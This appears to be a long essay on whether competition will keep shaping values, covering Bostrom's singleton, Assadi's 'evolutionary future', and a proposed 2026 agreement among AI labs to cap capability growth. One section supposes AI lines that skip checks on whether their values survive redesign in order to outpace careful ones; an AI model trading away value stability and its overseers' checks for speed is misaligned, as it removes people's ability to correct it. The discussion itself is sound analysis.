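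Biologists have since turned against the theory that signals have to be wasteful to be honest. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call that theory erroneous. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, showed mathematically that an honest signal can be stable even if sending it leaves the sender no worse off, or better off. Honesty depends on the trade-off facing a cheat, who must lose more by exaggerating than he gains. On the whole this supports Bostrom, who had already noted that an audit can be expensive to fake yet cheap for an honest client. If honesty doesn't require waste, future minds can trust one another without wasteful displays such as poetry. But it also means that display isn't always a burden, and competition wouldn't threaten art that benefited its maker enough to justify the effort.

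The two scenarios assume that consciousness, play and friendship make an agent less efficient, but nobody knows whether they do. Consciousness may come with abilities that any very capable mind needs, in which case the unconscious modules would lose to conscious rivals. Workers who enjoy their work may also do it better. Yet even a tiny loss of efficiency would eventually make agents with these traits rare if it persisted. If two types start equal in size and one grows 0.01 percent a year more slowly, it will be a millionth of the size of the other after about 138,000 years.

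An agent can also value something without spending resources on it now. One that loved music could compete as hard as one that cared only about work while there was territory to win, and build its concert halls afterwards. Instructions for what to do once there was nothing left to settle would add almost no mass to a starship. Competition would then select against enjoying music early, but not against loving it. Bostrom allows that some agents might survive by keeping such inclinations "perpetually suppressed", but they would have to do so forever only if the competition never ended. I think this is the biggest gap in his case for the two scenarios, though the objection fails if agents who put off music for a million years tend to lose interest in it.

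### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents that remain conscious and do some things for their own sake "eudaemonic". They could lose to more efficient rivals in two ways. They might run out of resources and die out, as species usually do when a competitor displaces them. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking.

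Small differences in growth have large effects on shares. Suppose eudaemonic agents grow by 1 percent a year, while a rival type starts at one millionth of their size and grows by 2 percent. The rival gains on them by a factor of 1.02/1.01 each year, so the two draw level when

(1.02/1.01)ᵗ = 1,000,000

which gives t ≈ 1,400 years. After another 1,400 years, the eudaemonic agents are only a millionth of the size of their rivals. Among uploads this could happen much faster. If one type doubled every week and the other every two weeks, the faster would make up a millionfold difference in about 40 weeks.

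In the slower example, the eudaemonic agents have multiplied more than a millionfold by the time their rivals equal them in number. Bostrom still thinks something has gone wrong for them, because the rivals have taken space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. He compares the rivals to "a ravaging fire". But he also says that efficient agents could be a benefit if they produced more resources than they took, even if the eudaemonic share fell, since what matters is how much eudaemonic agents have in total. A shrinking share is therefore a loss only compared with what they would otherwise have had. People who care mainly about whether their own civilization survives and flourishes may not mind that loss much. It is harder to dismiss in a finite world, where resources eventually stop growing and a shrinking share then means having less.

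### Preventing the rivals or taxing them

One remedy would be to prevent such rivals from arising. Advanced societies could probably eliminate random mutations. Uploads could check each copy against the original before running it, and biological parents could screen embryos or use cloning. But new types can arise without copying errors. Minds that swap modules may behave in unexpected ways, and so may people who enhance themselves or simply grow up and meet new ideas. To prevent this, a society might have to ban enhancement, individual experiments and any change in how it organised itself. Bostrom calls this a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself.

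Prevention might not even work, because some people alive today would already upload, copy themselves and give up leisure if doing so increased their numbers. Even if they were only one in a million, growth rates like those above would make them a majority within 1,500 years. Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them, so he gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

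Bostrom prefers to change what makes agents successful. All societies already do this, since laws, customs and other people's attitudes affect who prospers and who has children. A ban on outsourcing would be crude and expensive because much of it is useful. A tax on outsourcing, combined with a subsidy for eudaemonic minds, would keep it where it was most productive. For example, suppose eudaemonic agents and their competitors each own 100 units of wealth, and the competitors' wealth grows by 2 percent a year while the eudaemonic agents' grows by 1 percent. After a year, the competitors have 102 units and the eudaemonic agents have 101. Transferring half a unit leaves both with 101.5, and if the government does this every year, neither group gains on the other. Eudaemonic agents don't have to outcompete others everywhere. Unconscious robots could do useful work for them, as long as the robots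 left them enough room to live.

### Why a free market might not be enough

If people value eudaemonic lives, they can presumably pay for them without any subsidy. Someone might work hard for years and then spend their earnings on music. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough.

Property may be insecure. Efficient agents might rob the others in a coup, or more quietly get governments to pass laws in their favour. The others could rob them too, but he expects the more productive side to gain on balance. Even secure property rights would not help with unclaimed territory in space, which the fastest settlers would take.

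Values may also change between generations. If one eudaemonic agent in a thousand lost its eudaemonic interests in each generation, and no agent gained them, only 37 percent would still have them after a thousand generations. Bostrom suggests that uploads could guard against this with "safety pacts". Before modifying itself, an upload would give a trusted copy the power to reverse the change if it turned out badly.

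The third problem is free-riding. A million people might each be willing to pay 1,000 dollars to ensure that eudaemonic life survived, when 100 dollars from each would be enough. But each can see that their own 100 dollars would make almost no difference, so they spend it on something else, and eudaemonic life disappears even though everyone was willing to pay to save it.

Bostrom does not think that open conflict would necessarily destroy eudaemonic agents. Rival coalitions would probably contain both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, and every coalition would want allies. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side early and be safe from then on. But war would be a wasteful and dangerous way to reach that safety. Since the victorious alliance would itself be a kind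 of singleton, he thinks it would be better to create one without a war.

### From coordination to a single power

If only one country taxed its efficient agents, a rival could overtake it. In the example above, the country's economy would grow by 1.5 percent a year, while a rival with only efficient agents and no such policy would grow by 2 percent. Even if the rival started at a hundredth of the size, it would catch up in about 940 years. Selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level", as Bostrom puts it, with countries competing instead of individuals. Countries that foresaw this might abandon their policies long before anyone overtook them. A singleton would have no such rivals, so it could stay inefficient indefinitely.

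Readers of *Superintelligence 18* ran into the same difficulty when they tried to stop uploads from copying themselves into poverty. One proposed treating each upload and all its copies as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income to share. Another objected that groups that spent everything on competing could attack those that lived comfortably. The first reader had assumed a monopoly of force would prevent such attacks, and the second replied that this amounted to a singleton.

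A singleton can take forms other than a world government. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires only that it be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could all qualify, as could a moral code that required people to favour others who followed it, if it spread until everyone had an interest in obeying. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

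Such a broad definition makes the claim that only a singleton could control evolution easier to accept but less informative. If independent states taxed their efficient agents under a treaty that nobody could break or escape, that arrangement would probably count as a singleton. The claim then nearly reduces to the tautology that only something able to control evolution could control it. Bostrom shows that whatever controls evolution must bind everyone who could otherwise benefit from staying out, but not that power must be concentrated among a few actors.

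The argument also assumes that a slower-growing country would eventually have to give way, but such a country can keep its territory if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Binding agreements between independent powers might also slow the race enough. And a singleton might arise without anyone designing it. In *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that selection among uploads could favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might make global coordination easier, but they could also override human values, so being able to coordinate does not guarantee that anyone will steer evolution towards eudaemonic life.

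### Steering without stopping

Bostrom's singleton wouldn't necessarily halt evolution. It could permit novelty and experiment because it could step in later if something turned dangerous. It could also settle space, though perhaps only after it had learned to build colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. Hanson thought such tight control over distant colonies would be too hard to be likely. If he is right, a singleton that wanted to last would have to keep everyone at home, and would look much more like the government he fears.

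Bostrom would be satisfied with conscious machines that made friends and enjoyed music, so he does not ask for human rule. Even if unmodified humans stayed in charge for a million years, he would be satisfied only if they also kept efficient agents from taking the resources of eudaemonic ones.

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) describes a similar ambition without a single decision-maker. Physics, biological evolution and culture each gave rise to the next great force in history without foresight. People with foresight and enough ability to cooperate could for the first time decide which new forces gain influence. They could disagree about almost everything else, as citizens of a well-informed liberal democracy do, as long as they could prevent outcomes none of them wanted. New forces could still appear, such as a theory of ethics that people adopt because of the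 arguments for it, but people would understand and accept those forces before they had much influence.

Requiring a society to understand each new force in advance would limit open-ended evolution more than it seems to. Hughes and colleagues define open-ended systems as ones that keep producing things that are harder to predict, so the society would have to hold back the most surprising forces, at least until it understood them. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also think that effective steering would probably lead to value lock-in at some point, perhaps after a long period of reflection. Steering evolution might therefore lead someone to choose to stop it.

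Bostrom thinks a singleton of some kind is more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. Surveillance, lie detection and AI might continue this trend, although cryptography could work against it. He warns that a bad singleton would remove the remedies available today when a state fails: its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. Good enough surveillance and mind control might make a bad singleton permanent. A good singleton could reduce the risk by keeping a variety of societies within it. Trying to create one by force while other powers were still strong could itself be disastrous.

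Bostrom ends the 2004 paper by granting that a singleton might reduce some risks while increasing others, including the risk of a permanent, oppressive global regime. Even if only a singleton could prevent the worst outcome, he treats whether anyone should work towards one now as a separate question.

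## The case that competition will go on shaping values

Hanson fears that someone will stop evolution, and Bostrom wants someone to steer it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* asks whether anyone will be able to do either. It describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The competitors could be states, firms, religions or digital minds.

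The definition excludes competition that someone chose, such as competition for customers in a market that a government set up for that purpose. It also excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied. Assadi asks whether the most powerful actors could have chosen the world's direction before the process began. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explained that he judges this beforehand because the people who end up living in the result will probably think it reasonable, whatever it is. He leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad.

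### How farming replaced foraging

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming gets more food from a piece of land than foraging does. If a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers can be sicker and unhappier than the foragers and still win a fight over the valley. As farming populations grew and needed more land, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer.

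Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than foragers, and the writer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band of foragers that refused to farm would have left the valley to a band that accepted farming, so the change would have happened anyway.

Assadi admits that early farmers left no record saying they would rather have kept foraging. This account of their success is still an interpretation, though some people think ancient DNA supports it. He only needs it to be plausible, since it then shows how one of the largest changes in human life could have happened without anyone deciding on it.

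Farming also shows that competition can spread a value that does nothing to help its holders win, if the value belongs to a way of life that wins. Farmers displaced foragers because there were more of them, not because they had come to approve of hierarchy or slavery. Those attitudes spread with farming because they became common in the societies it made possible.

### Why the present may mislead

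Competition doesn't seem to shape modern life very much. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more energy would make them more competitive. Constitutions and religions preserve their founders' decisions for centuries, whether or not those decisions help anyone compete. Assadi accepts that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does, but he gives two reasons why this might not last.

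People currently have wealth to spare. Bostrom made a similar point about incomes above subsistence, and Assadi adds a reason to expect growth to end. Because the laws of nature are fixed, most tasks, such as growing food or cooling a room, probably have a best method, and progress slows as technology approaches it. If the population kept growing after that, income per person would eventually fall back to subsistence.

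Hanson calls the present interlude the "dreamtime", because people can keep beliefs and habits that do nothing for their survival. People living at subsistence have less room for error, and even their stranger customs may be useful. On Hear This Idea, Assadi described caribou hunters in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to hunt. This made their movements random, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid.

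Assadi is less sure than Bostrom that selection for larger families would end the dreamtime, though he thinks the copying of digital minds might end it.

His other reason is that technology now changes too fast for selection to make any one custom dominant. Suppose a custom helps the communities that adopt it grow 1 percent a year faster than the rest, and they start with 1 percent of the world's population. They would need about 460 years to reach half. If a new technology made the custom useless after 50 years, they would have reached only 1.6 percent. Selection would have been acting the whole time, but people would see no sign of it. If technology stopped changing, the same small advantage would have time to make the custom dominant.

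Stagnation could therefore also bring this evolution to a halt. In the past, new technology eventually overturned the dominant practices. Farming societies displaced foragers, and then the industrial revolution transformed farming societies. Assadi thinks that without further revolutions, one set of practices might stay dominant indefinitely. Novelty would end, and selection would become stabilising, because anyone who departed from the dominant practices would lose to those who kept them. This would resemble the halt under Hanson's immortal world government, except that nobody would be enforcing it.

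That outcome isn't certain even if technology does stop, since old strategies could go on displacing one another in a cycle.

Competition could also change what the competitors want. Assadi's examples are digital minds that come to fear underperforming, and space colonists that care only about making more colonists. Even if someone later gained control and chose a direction for the world, competition would already have shaped their values. Someone who wants present values to guide the future therefore can't wait indefinitely for a world government.

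### World government

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government would have a monopoly on force, so it could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but lead to a world nobody wants. Like Bostrom, Assadi notes the long trend towards larger political units, but he points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

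A world government might form peacefully. National elites already copy one another, and very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning. But international bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't use force to stop that country. A world government might also come from somewhere unexpected. In the year 600, someone wondering who would one day rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

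The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take the United States or China from about 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. This seems too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17 times relative to the rest of the world's, and the same factor would take a country from 15 percent to about 76 percent. That might still be enough to conquer everyone else, depending on their weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

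A world government might not last, either. Assadi points out that if one ruled for a million years and then broke up into competing states, it would have governed for only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth. If life has half a billion years left, as Hanson supposes, that part is 0.2 percent. Unmodified humans could therefore stay in charge for a million years and still lose control of the future to competition afterwards. They might even lose it during those million years, because a world government could choose a direction but might not, and its own factions and agencies would still compete with one another.

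### Agreements among rivals

Independent powers might restrain themselves without a government above them. Assadi's best example comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, since anyone who took a good spot out of turn would have met the person whose turn it was.

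Cooperation can work on a global scale too, as when countries agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But the fishers in Alanya had advantages that great powers lack. They could see cheating, and no one could have taken over the fishery by cheating for one extra day at a good spot.

States find it harder to make such bargains even when both sides would gain. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 percent of the land. But the land would make it stronger, and the weaker side couldn't be sure that it wouldn't come back for the rest. The need for secrecy can also obstruct a bargain. For example, the United States may be unable to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing information that would help an enemy prevent the retaliation.

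Technology might help enforce treaties. Countries could deposit money that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, or rivals could jointly build machines to enforce it. Assadi gives a discouraging example of how shared machines could go wrong. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

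Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts that anyone can be confident of this, because a large neural network may understand its own workings no better than we understand our brains. He is similarly cautious about the hope that people's goals will converge. They might converge if much political disagreement is about facts that better social science could settle, or if there are moral truths that people gradually discover. Otherwise, people may go on wanting incompatible things however much they learn.

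### Defence

If defence is much easier than attack, a group can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. The Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, may be an example. Farmers displaced foragers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they lacked the ships to reach the most isolated islands, and some Andamanese still live by foraging.

This example supports less than Assadi wants it to. The sea protected the foragers on the islands, but nearly everyone else still became a farmer. By Assadi's definition, the world still developed in a direction that almost nobody had chosen. Defence could prevent an evolutionary future only if it protected a large share of the world's people and resources before competition had determined who owned them. The sea also protected the islanders only until better ships arrived.

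Space might provide more lasting protection from competitors. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Whoever holds a group by then will be safe from outsiders, but they would first have to win the competition for it.

### Putting a number on it

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. Write E for an evolutionary future, G for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage. Then

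P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given no G and no C)

He doesn't defend specific numbers. For illustration, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that no world government forms, a 70 percent chance that strong coordination is also missing in that case, and a 70 percent chance that defence has no strong advantage if both are missing. The bound is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29 percent. This assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems long enough for the question to arise. If there is a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the bound falls to about 24 percent.

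For three equal factors to push the bound below 1 percent, each would have to be below about 0.22. This means giving each condition at least a 78 percent chance of holding even if the ones before it had failed. Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility requires being very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

The formula uses conditional probabilities because the factors are not independent. Strong defence makes conquest difficult, so if nobody has conquered the world, defence is more likely to be strong. Someone who initially put the chance of no defensive advantage at 70 percent might lower it to 50 percent on learning that no world government had formed. The bound would then be 21 percent.

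A bigger weakness is that the bound holds only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing. Assadi says at one point that it is, but elsewhere says only that it is hard to see how people could otherwise avoid such a future. There are at least three ways they might. Competition might happen to lead to a world people would have chosen anyway. It might be so weak that chance and fashion matter more, in which case neither choice nor competition would have produced the result. Weak coordination might also be enough where people lose very little by giving up an advantage.

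Assadi could reply to the case of luck that, as he told Hear This Idea, he cares about whether people were able to choose. But this reply changes the claim. If "evolutionary" just means that nobody was able to choose, the premise is close to true by definition, and the conclusion is less alarming, because an unchosen future could be one that almost everybody would have wanted.

A better estimate multiplies the formula's result by the probability that competition takes over when all three conditions fail. If that probability is one half, 29 percent becomes about 15 percent. A complete estimate would also add the chance that competition takes over even though at least one condition holds, for example because a world government exists but never uses its power. If that happens in a tenth of such cases, the total is about 22 percent. These figures are as uncertain as the guesses behind them, but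 they support Assadi's modest conclusion that ruling the possibility out would be a serious mistake.

### Patient agents

A more fundamental reason to doubt that unrestrained competition would change values is that it may reward certain behaviour without rewarding the values behind it. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, discusses a version of this argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and credits Carl Shulman with a similar one about space colonisation.

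Suppose I want to fill the universe with happy people and you want to fill it with copies of yourself. Christiano argues that I should gather resources just as you do, or join others to stop your expansion, and spend my share on happy people later. Then competition would not favour your values over mine.

Christiano argues that ruthless agents have so often beaten kind ones because most evolved creatures pursue short-term strategies. Those that want to help others do so immediately instead of seeking power first, so the ones that want power soon hold it. Agents that planned far enough ahead would all seek power first, whatever they wanted it for.

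On this view, selection favours patience. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and each earn 5 percent a year on it. One spends most of its income, so its wealth grows by only 1 percent a year, while the other saves enough to grow by 4 percent. After a century the second family has almost 19 times as much as the first, whether its members are misers or plan to give it all away. Christiano expects the most influential people a thousand years from now to be the heirs of people who care today about that distant future.

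Tomasik finds it plausible that altruism would survive, but he doubts that it would do especially well. Corporations and governments also plan strategically, and he can't see how caring about the world a million years from now would help anyone displace them. Selfish people could be just as patient if they expected to live very long lives. He therefore expects altruists to remain a minority, as they are among powerful people today. He also warns that such theoretical arguments are flimsy, since one can often easily find convincing arguments for opposite conclusions.

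Tomasik adds that much present altruism comes from emotions that serve no competitive purpose, and selection might remove those. Only altruism that serves a long-term plan would be safe. A world without people who help strangers on impulse would have lost something, even if the long-term planners who remained were generous.

### Careless successors

The patience argument assumes that agents can keep their values unchanged throughout the competition. Over a long enough period, every agent has to hand over power to successors, which could be its children, its copies or a redesigned version of itself. An agent that insists on successors with the same values has to check them, which may take a lot of resources that an agent that accepts any successor can use elsewhere.

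Suppose each redesign makes an AI system 50 percent more capable. A careless line of systems redesigns itself every 12 months, while a careful line takes 15 because it tests whether its values have survived each redesign. After 20 years, the careless line has made 20 redesigns and the careful one 16, so the careless line is about five times as capable. Patience doesn't help the careful line, because it falls behind by taking time to preserve its values, not by spending early.

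Extreme carelessness would not win either, because a line whose values changed completely with each redesign could hardly count as a line, and its members might turn on one another. Selection would presumably favour an intermediate degree of stability that depends on circumstances. Less stability would be best where there is new territory to claim or a new kind of mind to build, since moving fast is an advantage there and checking is hard, whereas haste gains less where everything already has an owner.

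History provides some weak support for this case. Many colonies broke away from the countries that founded them, and some became very influential, so countries that were willing to risk losing control of their colonies greatly influenced the world. The most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members think. But those societies may owe their success to other things, and human societies have never been able to copy values exactly. If digital minds could check their successors' values with almost no effort, those that skipped the checks would gain very little. Whether they could depends mostly on how well anyone can hold values fixed.

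One proponent of this argument thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that competition will continue to shape values indefinitely, at least to some degree. If it does, present values could not be expected to last unchanged, but they would not necessarily disappear. Animals still have bodily features that their ancestors evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, despite harsh competition ever since. Competition can allow path dependence, so the first artificial minds might influence all later ones without determining their values. Continued competition would also make it less likely that a single mind with one fixed and worthless goal would take over permanently, because such a mind would need the kind of stability that competition penalises.

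### An attempt to agree on limits

AI companies already face a version of this problem, because a company that stops to check its systems may fall behind one that doesn't. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but nobody could pass one without first showing that the safeguards were good enough. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

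An agreement needs something to measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower scores are better. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that most new abilities come from better prediction. He published OpenAI's own scores even though they would help competitors, and proposed that companies commit not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He expects transformative new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

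Rival companies would have to negotiate any such agreement quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year for OpenAI's models from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, models would have taken about 11 months to pass through Pachocki's range. At the new rate, they would take about seven weeks.

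Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures, but thought perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan thought a limit based on perplexity would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which poses its own difficulties for keeping models aligned with human aims, and that they could use the extra time to find better ways of training models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their prediction scores were about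 the same, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

A cap on one route to success could move the competition to another. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect for a single rule, but companies under a cap would also try harder to find ways around it.

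Agreeing on a shared measurement is also harder than it looks. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 1,200 units. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, the first averages 1 unit per token and the second 0.75, so the second would look closer to the limit although it predicts no better. Companies could fix this by measuring surprise per letter on a common set of texts, but they would have to agree on the texts.

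Anyone in Alanya could see a boat in the wrong place, but nobody outside an AI company can see its training runs. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but it would be fair if OpenAI never supplied the details. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which could help with checking.

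Rival AI companies have recognised the problem and published data that they would normally keep secret, but they haven't yet bound themselves to anything. This is perhaps slightly encouraging for Assadi's second condition, but an agreement among AI companies would not affect the rivalry between states. OpenAI does not want to end competition, which it says drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Under Assadi's definition, humanity would still be choosing its future for as long as companies competed within limits that people had deliberately set.

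## Whether unmodified humans would stop evolving biologically

People who never altered their own genes might stay as they are while everything around them changed. *Nature Is Still Molding Human Genes, Study Finds* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that some researchers think evolution hasn't much altered humans in the past 10,000 years. If they are right, lasting rule by unmodified humans would mean lasting rule by beings with something close to present human nature.

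### Why longer lives do not end selection

Natural selection depends on how many offspring people leave, so human evolution can continue even if everyone lives to eighty, since some people may have no children and others five. The usual reason for thinking it has stopped is that so few people now die young. For most of history, disease and hunger killed a large share of children, and genes that helped a child survive tended to spread. In rich countries nearly every child now grows up.

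Collins and Page (2018) give an example from Denmark in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Among Danes born in 1968 and 1969, 8.8 percent had at least four siblings, and they had 15.1 percent of the group's children born by the end of 1994. The group was then only about 26 years old, so part of the difference may come from having children earlier rather than having more overall.

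Modern life may have exposed new traits to natural selection. In twin studies of Danish women, the heritability of number of children (the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences) was near zero before birth rates fell and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. A plausible reason is that once people could choose the size of their families, the number of children they had began to depend on how much they wanted children and how careful they were with contraception.

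A society could end selection by making family size unrelated to genes, for instance by ensuring that everyone had exactly two children. The gene pool would still change, because every child carries several dozen new mutations. Those that have any effect are mostly harmful, and without selection to remove them, they would accumulate.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a simple formula to predict how fast selection changes a trait:

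R = h²S

In the formula R = h²S, R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, minus their whole generation's average. The heritability h² here includes only genetic effects that parents reliably pass on. The formula is a special case of Price's equation. If parents exceed their generation's average by one point, their children exceed it by only h² points, because transmission is imperfect.

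Suppose researchers measure boldness on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Bolder people have slightly larger families, so the average parent scores 100.3. If h² is 0.4, the average rises by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 points per generation. After ten generations, or about 250 years, it has risen by 1.2 points, which nobody would notice. After a hundred generations it has risen by 12 points, and someone with the original average score is less bold than almost four fifths of the population.

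Over the 40,000 generations in a million years, the same calculation gives a rise of 4,800 points, which is meaningless because neither S nor h² stays constant for that long. Selection uses up variation, mutation supplies more, and a trait that helps in one century may be a handicap in another. The formula works well for a few generations, but after that the result depends on how steady selection is.

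### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

DNA from old skeletons lets geneticists see how common a gene variant was at different dates. The largest study of this kind, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and from 6,438 living people.

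Their main difficulty was migration. If newcomers replace the local population, the newcomers' variants become common whether or not those variants help anyone survive. The team therefore measured how closely the people in the sample were related to each other. For each of 9.7 million variants, they then tested whether relatedness and the date a person lived together predicted who carried the variant better than relatedness alone. They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection in a consistent direction was above 99 percent. The typical selective advantage was just under 1 percent. In their model, a variant with that advantage that starts at a frequency of 10 percent reaches about a third after 10,000 years.

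Many of the clearest cases of recent natural selection involve the immune system. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20 percent frequency in the past 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*, a follow-up study, treats infectious disease as one of the strongest selective pressures of the period. It also mentions the hypothesis that asthma occurs partly because those defences are poorly suited to cleaner modern surroundings.

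Selection also changed direction. People with two copies of one variant of the TYK2 gene very often develop tuberculosis. The variant's frequency rose from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 percent, perhaps because different diseases had become common.

The anthropologist John Hawks argued almost twenty years ago that human evolution had accelerated, and he welcomes the result as confirmation. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, he says Akbari's team also interprets it as an acceleration, but the team is more guarded than that. If selection this strong had continued steadily for tens of thousands of years, human populations would differ completely at many places in the genome, yet they differ completely at only a handful. Akbari and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection keeps changing. They offer faster selection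 since the rise of farming as a second possibility, and they find that selection on immune traits grew stronger in the Bronze Age.

The number of cases found depends a good deal on method and sample. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world and identified 31 signals of selection. Akbari's team could not confirm 20 of the 38 signals that earlier studies had reported outside one complicated immune region. They also estimate that consistent selection caused only about 2 percent of the changes in the frequency of genetic variants, and that chance and fluctuating selection caused the rest. Even the smaller count is hard to reconcile with the idea that human evolution stopped when farming began.

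### Selection through family size today

Researchers can learn little from disease genes about whether human minds are changing. Psychological traits depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so researchers combine them into a polygenic score. The score is a sum of a person's variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in a large sample.

Akbari and colleagues calculated such scores for the ancient people they studied. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago.

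In modern populations, selection has been lowering the genetic score for educational attainment. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) combined a nearly complete genealogy of Iceland with genetic data on 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. The timing of births explains most of the effect. Higher-scoring women had their first child about seven months later, and if you exclude children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the score no longer predicts how many children a woman had. Time spent in education explains only part of the effect, since the score also predicted smaller families among women who had left school at the minimum level.

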